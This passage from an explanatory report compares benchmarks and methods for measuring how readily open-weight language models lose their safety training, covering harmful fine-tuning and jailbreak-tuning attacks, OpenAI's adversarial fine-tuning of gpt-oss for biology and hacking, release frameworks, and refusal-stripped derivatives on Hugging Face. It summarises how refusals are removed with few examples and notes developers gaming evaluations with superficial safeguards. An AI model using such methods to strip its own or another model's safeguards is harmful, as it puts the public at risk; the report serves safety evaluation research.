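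This is a good way to measure speed, but we can learn little about refusals from the published ranking. "Safety" here is the share of questions that a model gets wrong on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, and a model that never learned much biology counts as safe. If a model answers the same share, a, of questions correctly on the biology test and the general tests, its TRS is a(1 − a), which can't exceed 0.25. To score above 0.25, a model has to be better at general questions than at biology, whether or not it has safeguards.

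Phi-3-Mini ranked first of 11 models with a score of 0.358, and a Llama 3 model with the TAR defence ranked last with 0.145. The TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. Guessing among four options would give a safety score of about 0.75, so this model must have done worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to answer in the required format. Hossain and colleagues saw this problem in a TAR-treated Llama 3, which wrote out an option without giving the letter needed for scoring in 22% of its MMLU-Pro answers.

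The models in third, fourth and fifth place scored 0.321, 0.320 and 0.316, which is too close to rank them reliably. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the number of examples per training step for the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, its TRI fell from 0.314 to 0.292, which would put it sixth. This change is much smaller than the range from first place to last, but that shows only that the extremes are far apart, not that the ranking is stable, as Dahlgren and Muhamed argue it is. Each test also used only 100 questions, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

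Ordinary refusals would need to be tested more often. The ten-example attack on Llama 2 took five training steps, and testing every 100 steps would give the same result for a model that fails after five steps as for one that fails after 95.

### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

For a developer worried about weapons, what matters is how much a model could help someone once its refusals are gone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates this as

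effective dangerous capability = knowledge × compliance

The toolkit measures knowledge as accuracy on WMDP. It takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a refusal can't lower the score. Compliance is the share of open-ended requests about weapons or cyberattacks that the model answers. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of a model without its safeguards minus that of the released version.

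The researchers applied this to five Llama 3 models with between one billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with less than 5% of dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, or using another attack that needs no training, raised compliance to as much as 95%. The gap between the original and attacked models grew with model size, and the Qwen2.5 family showed a similar trend.

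A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean refusals are easier to remove. Suppose an attack raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model.

| | Knowledge | Before the attack | After the attack | Safety gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion weights | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The gap grows by more than half, although both models lose their refusals equally easily. These figures probably understate the difference in knowledge, because guessing alone gives 25%. With a correction for guessing, the small model scores about 40% and the large one about 80%.

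Ranking models by the gap can also mislead. Llama-3.3-70B complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other models before anyone removed its safeguards. This makes its gap smaller even though the released model is less safe. A developer comparing models should look at the capability after the attack as well as the gap.

Knowing the answers to harmless multiple-choice questions is only a stand-in for the ability to help with a weapon. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the product may overstate the danger if models do worse on truly dangerous questions. They also note that their datasets are small and may not reveal everything a model can do, so the product may instead understate the danger.

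### Why larger models can be both sturdier and more dangerous

The evidence on model size seems contradictory. Peng and colleagues found wider safety basins in larger Llama 2 models, and Chen and colleagues found that basins were hard to see in a Qwen model with half a billion weights but clearer and wider in larger ones. This suggests that larger models should keep their safety training better during fine-tuning.

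Attacks suggest that larger models lose their safety training more easily. In a small extension of *TamperBench*, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81, but under a jailbreak-tuning attack Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* fine-tuned 24 models on datasets with at most 2% harmful examples and found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster. The exception was probably Gemma 2, whose larger versions seemed to learn it more slowly.

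Both sets of results can be right, because random noise and fine-tuning test different things. If every weight gets a little noise of the same strength, the expected damage is proportional to the trace of the Fisher matrix, while the worst-case damage is proportional to its largest eigenvalue. For example, a small model might have a trace of 10,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 10, and a large model a trace of 5,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. Noise would then do half as much damage to the large model on average, but the worst-case change would do ten times as much. Chen and colleagues suspect that having more weights may make the worst-case direction more damaging, but they did not measure this.

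Larger models also learn more from each example, including examples of complying with harmful requests. Staying safe under large weight changes in most directions doesn't help a model much if a few training steps move its weights in the direction where the smallest change removes its safety training.

Another reason for the apparent conflict is that harm scores depend partly on the quality of the answers. A StrongREJECT score of 0.93 means that Llama-3-70B refused at most 7% of requests. The 8B model could have refused just as rarely and scored 0.83 because its answers were less specific or convincing. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also used StrongREJECT, so better writing may explain some of the faster learning it found in larger models. The safety gap would widen with model size even if the only difference were that larger models know more.

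The results for the 8B and 70B models also may not be directly comparable. The runs on large models used 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, while the main benchmark used 40 trials and 1,350 examples from another source. If the 8B figures come from the main benchmark, the attack setup differed as well as the model size. Hossain and colleagues conclude only that the larger models are about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

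Wide basins may still protect larger models in benign fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, for example, LoRA made only the smallest model, the one-billion-weight Llama, more harmful on average. Larger models also seem to keep more of their general ability. In experiments with *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the rated quality of harmless answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the drop was smaller in larger models. Keeping this ability helps honest users but also leaves an attacker with a more capable model.

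So if VISAGE rises with size, it could rank a large model and a small one correctly for benign fine-tuning but wrongly for deliberate misuse. *TamperTest* covers too few models to show whether tamper resistance depends on size. It reports that the two appear unrelated, but among its eight models without special defences, the rank correlation between size and TRI is about 0.43, which is compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one.

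### Cost, coverage and data

The four approaches differ greatly in how much work they take and what data the developer has to choose.

| Approach | Work for each model | Data chosen in advance | What it ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VISAGE | About 60 perturbed copies, no training | Harmful test prompts | Refusals under random noise |
| *TamperBench* | 320 training runs and one attack without training | Harmful answers, a French translation of them, and book excerpts | The most harm found by searching |
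| *TamperTest* | Four training runs, with tests every 100 steps | Mainly biology texts and conversations | Safety and ability during an attack |
| *The Safety Gap Toolkit* | A few training runs and one attack without training | Small harmful and benign datasets | Dangerous knowledge a user can get at |

*TamperBench* requires by far the most computation. The training runs in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* took three to nine hours each on up to four graphics processors. At that rate, 320 runs in sequence would take 40 to 120 days, although many *TamperBench* runs are shorter. Very large models are difficult for any method that trains them. The toolkit could not fine-tune the 405-billion-weight Llama on eight H100 processors, so the researchers wrote separate code and used a compressed version of the model.

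The search covers training settings much better than data. The harmful fine-tuning attacks in *TamperBench* all draw on one collection of harmful answers, and both benign attacks use excerpts from books. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on medical questions can't learn much from the result for book excerpts, because models respond very differently to different benign datasets. More harmful data can also make an attack stronger. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

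VISAGE doesn't require choosing a dataset, but it may not predict the result of fine-tuning on any dataset. The 16 undefended models in *TamperBench* would be convenient for testing whether it does. Computing VISAGE for them would take about 960 perturbed copies and no training. Researchers could then compare the scores with the results of the benign and the weakened attacks, which can vary much more between models than the worst-case results can.

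## What developers test before release and what users do afterwards

Researchers have mostly run attack benchmarks on models that anyone can already download, so the results come too late to affect the release. OpenAI, however, attacked its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025, and the results helped the company decide to go ahead.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they applied OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to a nearly finished version of the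 model.

Training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests easily removed its refusals. After mild adjustment of the training settings, it refused almost none of these requests, and its performance held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

They also tried to make the model as good as possible at biology relevant to weapons. They trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it questions about biology, chemistry and laboratory methods. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They therefore used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. They compared the trained model with the closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from other companies.

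| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

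The model's score on the long-answer test rose from zero to above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The released version scored zero because it refuses these questions. The model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

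Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The extra risk from releasing gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than their comparison suggests.

Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or system to find a hidden string. On harder, professional-level challenges, the model's score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. In many failures, the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up too soon, problems that have little to do with hacking.

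OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt oss model card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

These results don't establish the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by continuing the pretraining on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to the models already available, because a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level even if no single step looked important.

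### Capability that a refusal score can't see

VISAGE could not have predicted these results, because it measures whether a model refuses, not how good its answers are. The cyber tests are the clearest case, since gpt-oss never refused those tasks, even before the attack. Better training could have made the model far more skilled at hacking without changing how often it refused. Adding random noise to a model, as VISAGE does, can damage its abilities but won't teach it to debug a protocol or break into a server.

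In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding web search. But they removed the refusals so easily that only far more durable ones would have made a difference. For an attacker with a million dollars to spend, it hardly matters whether removing refusals takes ten training steps or a thousand.

A refusal score can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the pretraining data but the finished model has fragile refusals, it would get a low VISAGE score, even though an attacker who removed those refusals would gain little hazardous knowledge of biology. Several studies have found that such filtering survives fine-tuning better than safeguards added later, though it didn't obviously help with gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about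 as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

### Tests of later models

In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The American company Thinking Machines has since reported a similar test of Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that it released in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related science and cyberattacks. The company concluded that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

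The post gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was. The fine-tuning, as described, only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking, so the Inkling test is less informative about a well-funded attacker. Inkling's model card doesn't seem to offer much more, since the programmer Simon Willison found it much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories (Willison (2026), in *Inkling*).

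In October 2026, the French company Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 through its own service first and planned to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a less restricted version before it published the weights, according to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* adds that this version had limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities. Testing such a version resembles testing a model after an attacker has removed its refusals, but neither report mentions adversarial fine-tuning. Mistral was still training the model during the preview, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, so the testers may have worked with an earlier version than the one people later downloaded.

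Mistral argues that defenders need models that will find and fix software flaws, so it doesn't regard every refusal as good. In one test of this work, Large 4 scored 82%, while two leading closed models scored 0% and 1% and declined some of the tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. If the prompts used to calculate a VISAGE score included such tasks, a model built for defenders would score badly for doing work its developer intended it to do.

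Press coverage gives little evidence of whether other developers run these tests. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon's licence lets people fine-tune, modify and redistribute Ergo, which came out in December 2026. The article doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning, but it deals mainly with speed, price and coding scores, so the omission is only weak evidence that Amazon skipped this test. The same goes for Tom's Hardware's comparison of recent open-weight models, which includes Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot.

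### What current guidance recommends

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed guidance on such releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published in November 2026. They call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release. They also want developers to consider other ways of changing a model, such as deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model or training a new model on its outputs.

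Tse and colleagues advise developers to think of a release as a distribution of possible future variants. They sort the people who might make or use these variants into four groups, from ordinary users, who download what others have made, to well-resourced actors with budgets like a developer's. The groups affect one another, because once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and published the result, anyone can use it without knowing how to fine-tune.

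VISAGE is also an average over a distribution of variants, but its variants come from random noise, which no user applies on purpose. An average is also the wrong quantity for judging misuse. Suppose that 1,000 people publish modified versions of a model, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of publishing one that refuses nothing. The chance that at least one such version appears is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

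Even if the developer made the refusals durable enough to cut each person's chance to 0.05%, the result would still be about 39%. The average matters more for honest users, who mostly run their own version.

The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the full weights of a green-zone model only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned variants. Yellow-zone models require restricted or staged release, and red-zone models require suspension. As an example of staged release, Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened it more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is not an independent assessment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed.

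Tse and colleagues say that the remaining risk of a release depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, and that estimates of it are very uncertain. Task-agnostic scores such as VISAGE are meant to estimate how well safety training survives, but Tse and colleagues don't mention any. Casper and colleagues don't mention them either in their discussion of tampering tests, but they describe two problems that a good score could ease: nobody knows which attacks a developer needs to run and which are redundant, and fine-tuning is too expensive a way to test the thousands of models already online.

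### What users publish

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) looked at what people have made from open-weight models. They found about 2,700 derivatives of four popular models with one to two billion weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A keyword filter left about 1,300. A language model then rated how well each derivative's description explained its task, training method, data and safety, and the researchers picked a varied selection from the best-documented ones.

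The models Han and Takahashi considered included coding assistants, programs that call other software, cybersecurity tools and filters for unsafe content. Some developers had trained on harmful data or removed refusals on purpose. Han and Takahashi deliberately chose well-documented models of different kinds, so their selection can't show how common each kind is. Malicious users may not describe their models, or may not publish them at all. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

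Han and Takahashi tested derivatives of two of the original models on 15 public benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points from the aligned original. Negative numbers mean the derivative did worse.

| Derivative | Safety | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **From Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
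| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **From Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Safety fell in eight of the 11 derivatives, but a developer could not have predicted the size of the change from a derivative's purpose. Sushi-Coder, a coding model, lost far more safety than hh_harmful, a model trained on harmful data. The "Abliterated" model lost only about two points on these tests, although its maker had tried to remove its refusals. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained the most safety, but it also refused many more harmless requests, so it probably refuses more of everything.

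The seven Llama derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points, and the four Qwen derivatives gained an average of 0.7. (Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 for Llama because they include the pretrained version.) Individual changes spanned 20 points among the Llama derivatives and 32 among the Qwen derivatives. A single score for each original model could have explained at most the small difference between the two averages.

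Some of the spread may come from differences in the starting model rather than from fine-tuning. Aegis-SFT-DPO's results closely resemble those of the pretrained Llama, which scored 17.5 points below the aligned version on safety and 13.5 below it on general ability. The developer of Aegis-SFT-DPO may have started from the pretrained model. If so, there was no alignment to lose, and a score for the aligned Llama would not apply.

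Han and Takahashi also measured how far each derivative's refusal direction, the direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing, had turned from the original's. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama derivatives, but it was only weakly related to the overall loss of performance. Sushi-Coder's direction had hardly turned. Since a geometric measurement of the finished derivative is such a poor guide to that loss, predicting it from one made before fine-tuning should be even harder.

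### Where a score could help

A task-agnostic score is most likely to be useful for comparing checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. Checkpoints share an architecture, a size and usually a system prompt, so their scores are easier to compare than those of different models. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data or methods change materially. A developer could compute VISAGE after each such change and investigate any sharp drop, without repeating a full set of attacks every time.

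However, the developer shouldn't train the model to raise the score. Adding noise during alignment training would probably raise VISAGE by making refusals more resistant to noise, whether or not it made them more resistant to fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tampering tests already encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

Companies that want to adapt an open-weight model might also choose one using a score for how easily it loses its safety training. In Tom's Hardware's comparison from October 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 46, 45 and 44 on an index of general ability. The comparison also covers size and price, but it would not help a hospital judge which model is most likely to stay safe after training on medical records. A safety score could help the hospital choose between models of similar ability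 if experiments showed that the score works across model families.

But the hospital knows its own data, so it can test two or three candidates far more directly by fine-tuning them and counting refusals. A score would mainly help it draw up a shortlist when the candidates are very large. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and ordinary full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory. Computing VISAGE requires only enough memory to run the model, though running 60 altered copies would still take a lot of computation.

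A developer with a limited budget for attack tests can also use a score such as VISAGE to choose which checkpoints to attack. Testing ten checkpoints as thoroughly as *TamperBench* does would take 3,200 training runs. The developer could instead compute VISAGE for all ten and attack the three with the lowest scores. It would be wise to also attack one or two high-scoring checkpoints, chosen at random, to check whether the score predicts resistance to attack. The version the developer intends to publish needs a full set of attacks whatever its score.

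For a site like Hugging Face, which hosts models that people have already fine-tuned, counting refusals would usually be better than computing VISAGE. One pass through 80 harmful requests takes about a sixtieth of the computation and measures the model's current safety. VISAGE would be useful only if the site wanted to know what might happen when users fine-tune these models again.

A high VISAGE score isn't a good enough reason to release a model. Llama 2 scored high, yet fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals. Even a score that perfectly predicted the loss of refusals wouldn't measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both assessed their models on the assumption that attackers would remove the refusals, and under that assumption a higher VISAGE score doesn't make a model any safer to release.
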